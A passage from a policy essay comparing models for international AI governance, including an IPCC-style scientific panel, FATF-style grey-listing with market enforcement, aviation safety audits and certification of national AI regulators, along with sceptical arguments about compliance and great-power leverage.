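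A broader and more inclusive process would have been slower. Many countries care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about extreme risks, and might ignore a report that dealt only with the risks. But covering more topics creates more room for disagreement, and giving governments a say over the text may weaken it. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single organisation could meet all these demands, and recommended two reports.

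| | **UN report** | **Independent report** |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of AI in general | Risks from the most advanced AI |
| **How often** | Every few years | At least once a year |
| **Who controls the text** | Scientists and governments together, much as in the IPCC | Independent academics |
| **Role of governments** | Take part throughout | Limited, for example to endorsing the questions |
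| **Possible host** | The UN | The OECD, a network of AI safety institutes, or the International Science Council |

Scientists writing the independent report could handle forecasts and other uncertain subjects that governments would be tempted to politicise. The UN could draw on their work, and a formal request from the UN would give that work more political weight. Pouget and colleagues warn against tying the reports too closely, since a dispute at the UN could then hold up both. They also suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

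The division of labour makes sense, but it leaves open what happens when the reports disagree. A government that disliked the scientists' warning could cite the UN's milder version. Pouget and colleagues say that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. That choice would sacrifice some speed and technical depth for wider acceptance, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much difference wider acceptance makes. The IPCC has the longest record on that question.

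### What the IPCC changed in treaties and targets

The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990. The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the UN General Assembly noted the findings that year and decided to begin negotiating a climate convention, which governments adopted in 1992. On an older web page, the IPCC credits the assessment with a "decisive role" in creating the convention.

That is the IPCC's judgement of its own work, but the timing makes some influence very likely. The report was probably not the only cause, as the General Assembly had already asked the new panel in 1988 to consider what a climate convention might contain. The negotiators also used the science selectively. They accepted in the convention that there was a problem but included no binding cuts, although the IPCC had calculated in 1990 that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would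 take immediate emission cuts of more than 60%.

The second assessment, in 1995, found that "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", a sentence that *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* calls historic. Governments agreed binding targets for rich countries at Kyoto two years later. The order of events is again consistent with the assessment having influenced the agreement, but negotiations towards those targets had begun before the assessment came out.

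The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming is a better case because its numbers can be traced in later decisions. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to report on what that would involve. The IPCC found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Within days, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked their official climate advisers to reconsider Britain's long-term target. In June 2019 Parliament raised the target from an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050 to net zero. The 2021 Glasgow climate agreement repeated both the 45% figure and the mid-century date.

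Evidence of influence on targets is rarely clearer than this. *Politics of Approval* describes more generally how sentences and figures from the summaries pass into ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. But small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C goal for years, and governments had adopted it before they asked the IPCC for the report. The scientists added a deadline, which the school strikes of 2018 and 2019 helped to publicise. Governments have not agreed on an aim for AI, and this case suggests that a panel is most useful when they have already agreed on one but don't know what it requires.

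### The effect on emissions

Global greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since 1990, as the IPCC acknowledged on the 30th anniversary of its first assessment. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, so the rise doesn't show that it failed. To credit it with a reduction, one would have to show that its reports led governments to adopt stricter policies and that those policies cut emissions.

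There is decent evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. *The effects of climate policies on emissions* reviews 187 studies and finds a median reduction of about 5% a year compared with having no policy, though the results vary a lot. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* uses data from 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. It finds that each new climate law lowered a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% a year during its first three years, and by 1.79% a year after that. The laws in force in 2016 were associated with emissions 5.9 billion tonnes lower that year. Other estimates are smaller, and the IPCC's sixth assessment gives a range of 1.3 to 5.9 billion tonnes a year.

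Evidence that IPCC reports caused the policies is much weaker. In *Do Policymakers Respond to Science?*, Feng and Schmid (2026) find that governments tighten climate policy as scientific evidence mounts. But this is a correlation, and heat waves, elections or cheaper solar panels could also produce it. The IPCC's effect is also unusually hard to study because it publishes the same reports for every country at the same time, so there is no group of countries without an IPCC to compare with the rest.

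A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on this missing link. If IPCC reports were responsible for 1% of the emissions cuts from climate laws in 2016, they prevented 59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, using the highest estimate of those cuts. Hausenloy and Dennis put the IPCC's proposed budget for 2022 at about $6 million, so the cost would be around 10 cents a tonne, leaving out the report writers' unpaid time and the cost of the policies. The 1% is invented, and the true share could be nearly zero or many times higher. But a panel costs so little that it would be worth funding even if its influence were slight. Relying on a panel alone to prevent a catastrophe would be much riskier, because three decades of reports have not been enough to make global emissions fall.

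### The false-consensus objection

Some critics think a panel would do harm. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, responded to the 2023 proposals with *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The article lists criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warns that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies may sell them. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's James Broughel says that international bodies push scientists towards "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics.

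Curry (2021), a climate scientist and longtime critic of the IPCC, argues that agreement among experts is evidence only if they were free to disagree. If their careers or reputations depend on one answer, they will tend to give it whether or not it is true. Curry also cites the communication theorist Jean Goodwin, who argues that once the IPCC had announced a consensus, its scientists had to consider how each new statement would affect their ability to defend it.

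There is some evidence for the charge of pessimism. PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026), a partisan commentary, reports a study by Galiani and colleagues, who used three AI systems to score climate findings as they passed from the technical chapters to the summaries and then to the media. The study found that both the IPCC and the media amplified the findings across six assessments and 33 years. A Fox News article makes a similar complaint, that politicians write the summaries and sensationalise the science.

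Other critics find the IPCC too cautious. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, describe the dispute over sea-level rise in the fourth assessment (2007). The chapter's authors left out new and still uncertain work on how ice sheets break up, and the climate scientist James Hansen argued that the need for consensus had made their projections troublingly low. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the IPCC is about right, because the two complaints concern different stages and could both be true. Chapter authors may leave out alarming research that is still uncertain, while the people who write the summaries may overstate what remains.

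The IPCC's rules do not require unanimity, which is the main reply to the false-consensus objection. Under the IPCC principles, authors are to describe well-supported minority views, and if governments cannot agree on a report, their differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Authors also state how confident they are in each finding, and have given "low confidence" to some important ones, including those on how fast the Antarctic ice sheets might add to sea-level rise. The British-led AI report also allowed dissent, and Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative used this to object that the report's tone was "excessively negative".

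This answers the claim that a panel must hide disagreement, but not Curry's point about incentives. De Pryck and Hulme observe that countries and scientists rarely use the IPCC's procedure for minority reports. Perhaps few disagree, or they expect to be penalized for saying so. De Pryck and Hulme suggest that the IPCC help dissenters write minority reports, and that it use votes or structured surveys of experts to show how opinion is divided. An AI panel would have even more reason to do this. If half its members thought a catastrophe very unlikely and half thought it quite likely, a compromise sentence that all of them could sign would hide that split, which is what governments most need to know.

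CEI's worry about stacked author teams also applies to AI, though governments may not be the main problem. A handful of firms employ many of the experts, so a panel that drew on them would be asking people to assess the risks of their employers' products.

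## The case for peer review backed by loss of market access

Few governments would let inspectors into their data centres, and any government can ignore a scientific panel. Supporters of an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) think it could avoid both problems. The FATF has no treaty behind it and no right to search, yet most countries have rewritten their financial laws to meet its standards.

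### How the FATF reviews a country

The FATF's standards are 40 recommendations to governments, which include criminalizing money laundering and terrorist financing, requiring banks to check who their customers are, and finding out who really owns companies. The recommendations are not legally binding, but most governments outside the FATF have promised, through its regional partners, to follow them.

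The mutual evaluations are slow and fairly intrusive. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe a team of about five experts, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing. The team studies the country's laws, then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks pass before the FATF's plenary, the meeting of its members, discusses the report. The country can comment on drafts and dispute its ratings, but the plenary decides the final text.

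Every country gets two sets of ratings. The first covers how well its laws match each recommendation, on a scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The second covers how effective the country is in 11 areas, such as convicting money launderers. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second. According to the FATF (2025), the current round of evaluations puts more weight on results, and Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through it.

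A country with enough bad ratings becomes eligible for the grey list, but it first gets time to improve. The plenary decides on listings three times a year. A listed country makes a "high-level political commitment" and agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The plans are quite specific. In its June 2026 list, for example, the FATF (2026) tells Bolivia to supervise estate agents, lawyers and accountants according to the risk they pose, and to prosecute more money laundering.

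To get off the list, a country must complete its plan and then show visiting assessors that the reforms are real. Monaco committed to its plan in June 2024, and the FATF judged two years later that it had largely finished. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF took Monaco off the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vietnam stayed on the list, and *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF formally warned it about slow reform. Haiti has been on the list since 2021 and has missed all its deadlines.

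The black list is for countries that do not cooperate or make too little progress, and three are on it. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks check business with Myanmar more closely.

### How banks impose the cost

Banks raise the cost of doing business for countries on the FATF's grey list, even though the FATF does not ask for any penalty. In its June statement, the FATF says it is not calling for extra checks on these countries and that its standards do not envisage banks cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks do so because they fear their own regulators. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions.

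Regulators expect banks to look harder at risky customers, but there is no agreed way to measure a country's risk. The FATF's list is a convenient answer because banks can load it directly into their software. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks leave. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) calls this "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. Local banks respond by asking their own government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

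So the FATF does not need to persuade its members to impose sanctions each time. But this depends on national regulators being willing to fine banks, especially in the countries with the biggest financial centres. Without those fines, banks would have much less reason to care about the list.

### The aviation counterpart

Aviation has a similar system, though governments impose the penalty themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for civil flying. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each government has the laws, trained inspectors and licensing procedures needed to supervise its airlines. ICAO publishes the results but cannot stop an airline from flying.

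The United States does have that power over its own airports. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether countries whose airlines fly there, or want to, meet ICAO's standards. It judges the country's regulator, not individual airlines. If the regulator fails, the FAA puts the country in "Category 2". The country's airlines may then keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones. American airlines may not use their own flight numbers to sell seats on those carriers' flights.

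The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could then no longer open new routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator, and the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023. The EU goes further and publishes a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU, which sometimes includes every airline from a country.

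The penalty works well in aviation because it is narrow and easy to apply. An aircraft has a known nationality and has to land somewhere, so an airport can turn it away. The aircraft's home country also knows what it has to fix.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues applied this model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. It would check whether a country's AI rules met an international standard and whether its regulator enforced them, leaving the regulator to deal with companies. The scheme would exclude military AI.

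Member countries would penalise uncertified countries by banning imports of goods that relied on AI from those countries anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to them. The aim is to make lax rules an expensive way for a country to attract AI companies. Belfield's later plan for a Secure Chips Agreement keeps the certificate but relies mainly on restricting chips. This version is probably more practical, because customs officers can identify a chip but can't tell whether a car part was designed with an uncertified model.

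Certification has some advantages over an inspectorate. The international staff could be small, since national regulators would do most of the work. Foreigners would need to see the regulator's files and question its officials, but might not need access to a company's models. And a government that fell short would face a consequence without a Security Council vote.

The main difficulty is finding an equivalent of the banks. Cloud providers, chipmakers, insurers and large corporate customers could all check whether a developer came from a certified country. But they would have little reason to turn away profitable business unless their own governments penalized them for accepting it, as financial regulators penalize banks. Without such penalties, an AI list would mostly be a public rating.

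### Whether listing changes laws

The best evidence for the FATF's influence is the spread of laws against financing terrorism. Many governments passed such laws after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but most of the laws had large gaps. The FATF began its current listing process in February 2010. In a 2023 talk on the book *The Bankers Blacklist*, Morse counted about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 about six years later.

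Morse tracked how long countries took to adopt a strong law, comparing those the FATF listed with those it did not. After 60 months, the probability of having one was about 25% for unlisted countries and almost 100% for listed ones. The listed countries had started further behind, as none had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those never listed. Germany and Brazil, which stayed off the list, were slower than some listed countries.

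This is unusually strong evidence for a body without formal powers. The FATF does not list countries at random, so some might have reformed anyway. But it lists countries with weak rules, which one would normally expect to reform more slowly than the rest. Morse also found that countries reformed fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as one would expect if financial pressure was the cause.

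The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of market pressure from that of the rest of the process. A listed country also gets a detailed plan, deadlines and regular attention from foreign officials, and some governments might respond to those even if banks did nothing. This matters quite a lot for AI, because a new body could copy the plans and deadlines more easily than it could reproduce the pressure from banks.

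### Whether listing costs money

Economists have disagreed about whether the grey list drives money away. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found the largest effect. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

The main problem for such a study is that a country in trouble may lose investors and get listed at about the same time. Kida and Paetzold therefore began with 2,842 variables that might matter, including interest rates, credit ratings, growth forecasts and combinations of these. They then used double-selection lasso, a statistical method that selects the variables that predict capital flows and those that predict listing, and controls for both groups when estimating the effect of listing.

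They estimated that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Separately, they estimated that foreign direct investment was lower by 3.0% of quarterly GDP and purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the 7.6% reduction would be about $1.9 billion in each affected quarter.

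The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the main estimate covers the quarter of each announcement and the three quarters on either side. With only one quarter on either side, the effect falls to 4.8%. Kida and Paetzold also found that inflows recovered after the initial drop, so it would be wrong to treat 7.6% as a permanent loss.

Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used a similar method with more data and got a smaller figure. Across 86 countries, 45 of which were listed at some point, inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication, which helps separate the effect of the list from that of a slowly worsening economy. Countries that left the list regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost.

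Other researchers find no reliable effect. Morse estimated that listing reduced lending by foreign banks by about 15%, but only ten listed countries had complete enough data for that estimate. In a wider comparison of 47 listed and 88 unlisted countries, the reduction is only 2% or 3% and could easily be due to chance. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, conclude that the lists may not get their influence from markets. Banks have many lists to consult, and they can buy reports on individual customers that are more informative than a country's name.

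The newer estimates suggest that a moderate loss is more likely than none, at least for open developing economies. But governments that expect a large loss may respond even if the actual loss is small. Finance ministers who fear being listed will change the law before anyone can measure what listing would have cost. An AI body might benefit from the same fear at first, but it would have no record to make its threat credible.

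### Laws that nobody applies

The most serious objection to the FATF's record is that passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. CoinGeek cites the FATF's own estimate that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states at least largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed that HSBC's Swiss bank helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms around the world that had routinely broken the rules.

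In a field experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested enforcement directly by posing as customers and emailing thousands of company-formation agents, which set up companies for a fee. They asked the agents to set up a shell company, which has no real business, and keep its owner's identity secret. Under the FATF's standards, the agents should have insisted on proof of identity. The researchers varied the emails at random, so that some came from apparently harmless customers and others from customers who should have worried the agents. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for secrecy.

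Many agents were willing to go ahead without proper identification, and reminding them of the rules did not make them noticeably more careful. Surprisingly, agents in tax havens followed the rules much more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Nershi cites similar experiments with banks, in which wealthy countries were again among the worst.

This experiment gives grounds for supporting the FATF's method as well as for criticising it. Tax havens had been targets of international lists since 2000, and by the time of the emails their agents had started asking for passports. The United States had never been listed, and its states let agents form companies with few questions. The difference could have other causes, since many havens license their agents and most American states did not. But it is roughly what one would expect if pressure works and the FATF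 applies it mainly to weak countries.

Nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering because, as Morse points out, there is no good data on the amount laundered. Countries that pass strong laws against terrorist financing do have fewer and less deadly attacks afterwards, but Morse accepts that governments may pass such laws when they are already taking other measures against terrorism.

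Defenders reply that laws have to come first, because police cannot easily get evidence or an extradition from a country where the act is legal. The effectiveness ratings are then meant to assess whether those laws work in practice. That is fair, but the ratings depend on experts' judgement after a short visit. Judging the effectiveness of AI regulators would be harder. Reviewers could confirm in an afternoon that a country had a law on testing frontier models, but they might need years to learn whether its regulator would notice a dangerous one.

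### Harm to poor countries and charities

Much of the burden falls on countries that had little to do with the problem. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) find that wealth and size are the main influences on how well a country complies, and suggest that the fixed costs are too high for small or poor countries. Even a country with few banks needs trained staff and computers for its financial intelligence unit.

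The lists reflect this. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been listed, and of those on the 2025 list it classes only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands as part of the Global North. Foreign banks can also overreact. Morse describes Caribbean countries that went from four or five international banks to one, and says that for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Stricter rules were only part of the reason the banks withdrew, but the people affected included workers' families who relied on money from abroad.

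Charities have suffered similarly. The FATF's standard on preventing terrorists from exploiting charities gave governments a reason, and sometimes an excuse, to restrict legitimate groups. The FATF has since rewritten the standard to protect ordinary charitable work, and now asks governments to keep humanitarian funds and remittances flowing to listed countries. But it cannot order a bank to keep an unprofitable customer. A body that triggers a penalty has little control over its size when the penalty depends on thousands of private companies.

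The FATF has also changed its criteria so that its new round of reviews focuses more on its members and richer countries, and mostly spares the least developed. An AI scheme could do the same with little loss of safety, since very few countries could train a frontier model. It could fully exempt countries without large data centres, but would need to ensure that they could still buy AI services from certified countries. Otherwise Malawi, for example, might lose access to a medical chatbot because it had no regulator for frontier models, even though nobody there was building them.

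### Lenience to the powerful

The FATF sometimes acts against its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. The FATF later threatened to suspend Turkey and then put the country on its grey list. South Africa, another member, was on the list until October 2025.

The largest members have had much less to fear. *Countering Terrorist Financing via Non-Profit Organisations* (2015) reported that 83% of FATF members fell short of the standard on charities. Few of them suffered for it. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The United States has never been on the grey list. Russia was on the FATF's first blacklist from 2000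 to 2002. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed it since the invasion of Ukraine, despite Ukraine's repeated requests for a blacklisting.

Part of the explanation is that members decide by consensus. Another part is that listing the United States would hardly work, because a bank in Frankfurt can manage without customers in Yemen but not without access to dollars. The system relies on a few countries that everyone needs to trade with, and it cannot easily shut them out.

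### Who could shut out the leading AI states

The same problem would be worse for AI. The countries at the centre of finance are mostly the ones that enforce the rules on others, whereas the United States and China are both at the centre of AI and the main source of the danger. A certification scheme that could not put pressure on either would mainly regulate the countries that pose the least danger.

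Other countries have some leverage over the United States through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply the United States if it were uncertified, but it is hard to imagine either government trying, because both depend on American protection and ASML's machines contain American parts.

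The United States began restricting China's access to chips in 2022. Chinese companies have kept building strong models, and China has invested heavily in making its own chips. This suggests that a large country will look for substitutes before it accepts outside supervision. But the restrictions are an imperfect test of certification, because Washington never offered to lift them if China regulated AI well. A country can leave the grey list by carrying out its plan, and much of the list's influence probably comes from that.

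Customers may have more influence than suppliers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose model off the European market, and Macron's suggestion to make market access depend on the Paris Call rests on the same idea. Aviation has a precedent. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, China grounded the model in March 2019 and Europe followed, both before the FAA did. Boeing could not ignore either market, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

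That action targeted one product after 346 deaths. Refusing all AI from the United States would be much harder. Importing countries would have to give up tools that their companies use every day, and Washington has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it dislikes. A single country would probably lose such a dispute. A group that included the EU, Japan, India and Britain might do better, especially if it blocked only particular models from companies whose regulator had failed a review.

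Certification looks more useful against a different danger, that a developer might move to a country with weak rules. The United States and China could both want to prevent that, and together they could make almost any other country comply, but they would first have to adopt the standards themselves. The FATF began with an advantage here, because the G7 governments that wanted the rules also supervised the banks that would make other countries follow them.

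## The case against a global AI monitoring body

Losing access to markets would put little pressure on the United States or China, and some people doubt that any design for a global body would do better. They object that monitoring does not change what governments do, that the strongest countries will escape it, and that AI is the wrong kind of technology to monitor.

### Do governments only promise what they already meant to do?

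Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but that may not show that monitoring works. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments may simply choose easy treaties. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Crediting a treaty for behaviour its members would have shown anyway is the same kind of error, which social scientists call a selection effect.

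The argument then depends on a treaty's "depth", or how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. On many issues, each government would like the others to keep the rules while it breaks them. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do, so deterring cheating requires heavier punishment. Governments that cannot or will not punish one another therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them, which is not evidence that they would keep deeper ones.

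Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each country threatens to suspend it for two periods when the other cheats. A cut of more than about 37% will not hold even if each threatens to end the treaty forever. Each country values a period at 95% of the one before, so if the treaty ends, it loses 19 times one period's benefit (0.95 ÷ 0.05). It will cheat if doing so for one period gains it more than that. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but some limit will exist whenever deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

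The historical record fits the theory fairly well. The first US–Soviet agreement on missile numbers, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly what each side had or was already building. The next agreement would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

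The large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are an exception to the theory that deep cooperation requires provisions for punishment, since the cuts had none. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. That explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

A promise to publish a safety policy would be shallow, because most leading AI developers already do so, while a promise to stop training more capable models would be very deep. If cheating gave one country a decisive lead, the others might be unable to punish it afterwards, which would make an AI limit harder to sustain than a tariff cut.

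### The reply that most breaches are not deliberate

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that governments generally try to keep their promises. It accepts that statistics can't prove or disprove this, but gives several reasons to believe it. Officials don't have time to keep reweighing the pros and cons of every treaty, so they follow the rules they have. Negotiations, which often take years, shape the treaty around the interests of the governments that sign it. Most officials also feel some obligation to obey the law.

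If that is right, most breaches need an explanation other than cheating. Chayes and Chayes offer three:

- **Ambiguity.** A 1972 treaty required early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country, and the Soviet Union put some of them up to 400 km from its border.
- **Incapacity.** Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.
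- **Time.** Governments have to pass laws and industries have to replace equipment, so a country can be behind without having broken faith.

The remedies are clearer rules, money, technical help and more openness. Punishing a country for its lack of statisticians would not produce any statistics.

Review deals with most of the remaining cases. Other governments ask for an explanation, examine it, and rule out excuses until the offender must comply or openly defy the rule. The best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border, which Moscow claimed was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Washington had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so persuasion was not the only pressure on Moscow.

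Some violations don't fit this account well. Downs and colleagues point out that the main offenders in international fisheries were often rich countries that could have monitored their catches if they had wanted to. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave governments enough time to comply, yet the more capable governments complied no better than the others.

Both sides cite the success of rules for oil tankers. A 1954 treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but nobody could watch the ships and many captains ignored it. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the tanks were easy to check. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a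 day. Both probably mattered, since ports can't detain ships for breaches they can't detect, and without some penalty owners had little reason to buy the tanks.

The disagreement depends heavily on what governments want. If each government would cheat even when it was sure the other was complying, the reassurance that supporters of an AI inspectorate hope for will not sustain a treaty. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument fails if the temptation to cheat is rare. They also think monitoring is useful, though mainly because of how others respond to what it finds.

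### Binding the weak and sparing the strong

Even if pressure works, a sceptic may doubt that anyone can apply it to a great power. Economic sanctions work best against weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans for plutonium extraction plants in South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for protection, but no country could have put the same pressure on the United States.

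In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA as an independent organisation. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted Washington by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq. This is good evidence of independence, but it did not stop the United States from invading.

Powerful countries can also limit a body before it starts work. France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which some people expected to become an IPCC for AI. Before it began in 2020, the first Trump administration demanded a clause that barred the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy". Bryson, who was one of the partnership's experts, writes with Backovsky that the steering committee took this to mean the experts could not study AI governance at all.

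The World Trade Organization shows that strong enforcement powers don't solve the problem. Downs and colleagues praised its new procedures in 1996. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases after December 2019.

Krasnoyarsk is the main counterexample, because a superpower yielded to pressure. But the pressure came from another superpower, under a treaty between the two. The case supports the idea that rivals of similar strength can monitor each other, and offers little evidence that a UN agency could monitor either.

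### Software, speed and private developers

The third objection would apply even if the great powers were willing. Hatz lists the role of private companies and the technology's fast, unpredictable development, along with the familiar complaints that software is intangible and that people disagree about the risks.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a similar case in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because advanced work may be secret, AI has a huge number of users, and developers can build it into many civilian and military systems. He considers verification practically impossible. Kozyulin was speaking as an expert, so his comments are not evidence of the Russian government's position. He was also responding to calls for a comprehensive ban,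 which would be much harder to verify than a limit on a few very large training runs.

Backovsky and Bryson, like Belfield, reply that computing depends on physical equipment. They add that the IAEA deals with nuclear technology in medicine and agriculture as well as in power stations, so a technology's many uses need not rule out an international agency. Neither point helps much with finished models, which people can copy.

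Speed may be the harder problem. Governments can change a treaty's technical rules faster by putting them in an annex and amending it by vote. The International Civil Aviation Organization updates its safety rules in roughly this way, without renegotiating its treaty. But even an annual vote would be slow for a technology that changes every month.

### National law and small groups

Many sceptics would rather rely on national regulators, and the work of Chayes and Chayes gives them some support. Governments that agree to cut sulphur dioxide still have to pass laws, write detailed regulations and enforce them, because the pollution comes from power stations and vehicles. A treaty on AI companies would require the same work. Even rich countries find this difficult. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls.

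National regulators can order a company to hand over documents, fine it, and take it to court. A new global body would probably have none of these powers. Building national regulators first therefore seems sensible, whether or not a global body follows. But national law does little to stop dangerous models made abroad, and it gives a government no way to see what a rival is doing.

An agreement among a few countries might set stricter rules and enforce them. Downs and colleagues tentatively suggest that a group can do this if it admits only governments that will rarely need to break the rules. A small group suits AI unusually well because so much of the computing power is in the United States and China.

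The drawback of a club of advanced countries is that all other countries would have to trust its members. Hatz notes that plans for such a club risk deepening the division between advanced countries and the rest, a criticism people also make of the nuclear regime. Anyone who opposes a global body because it would go easy on powerful countries should be at least as worried about a club those countries run for themselves.

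### The American and Chinese positions

The US government has rejected a global body more than once. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios said the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that the US wanted countries to control their own AI policies and preferred to work with like-minded nations. Kratsios repeated the rejection in February 2026 and called for rules specific to each sector and use (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

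This position rests on more than doubts about whether a global body would work. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an ambition to make American AI the world's benchmark, and quotes Kratsios calling existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government with those views would have little reason to want a monitoring body, even one it expected to work.

China has been friendlier to the UN. In September 2025 it supported a central role for the UN in AI governance, according to an NBC News report summarised in MEXC's *The US rejects the UN's centralized AI governance* (2025). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China has also been courting other countries with open-source AI. Supporting the UN's role does not commit China to letting inspectors into its data centres, so this is weak evidence that it would accept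 an inspectorate.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly about AI. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to the news site NOTUS. Officials held the first dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

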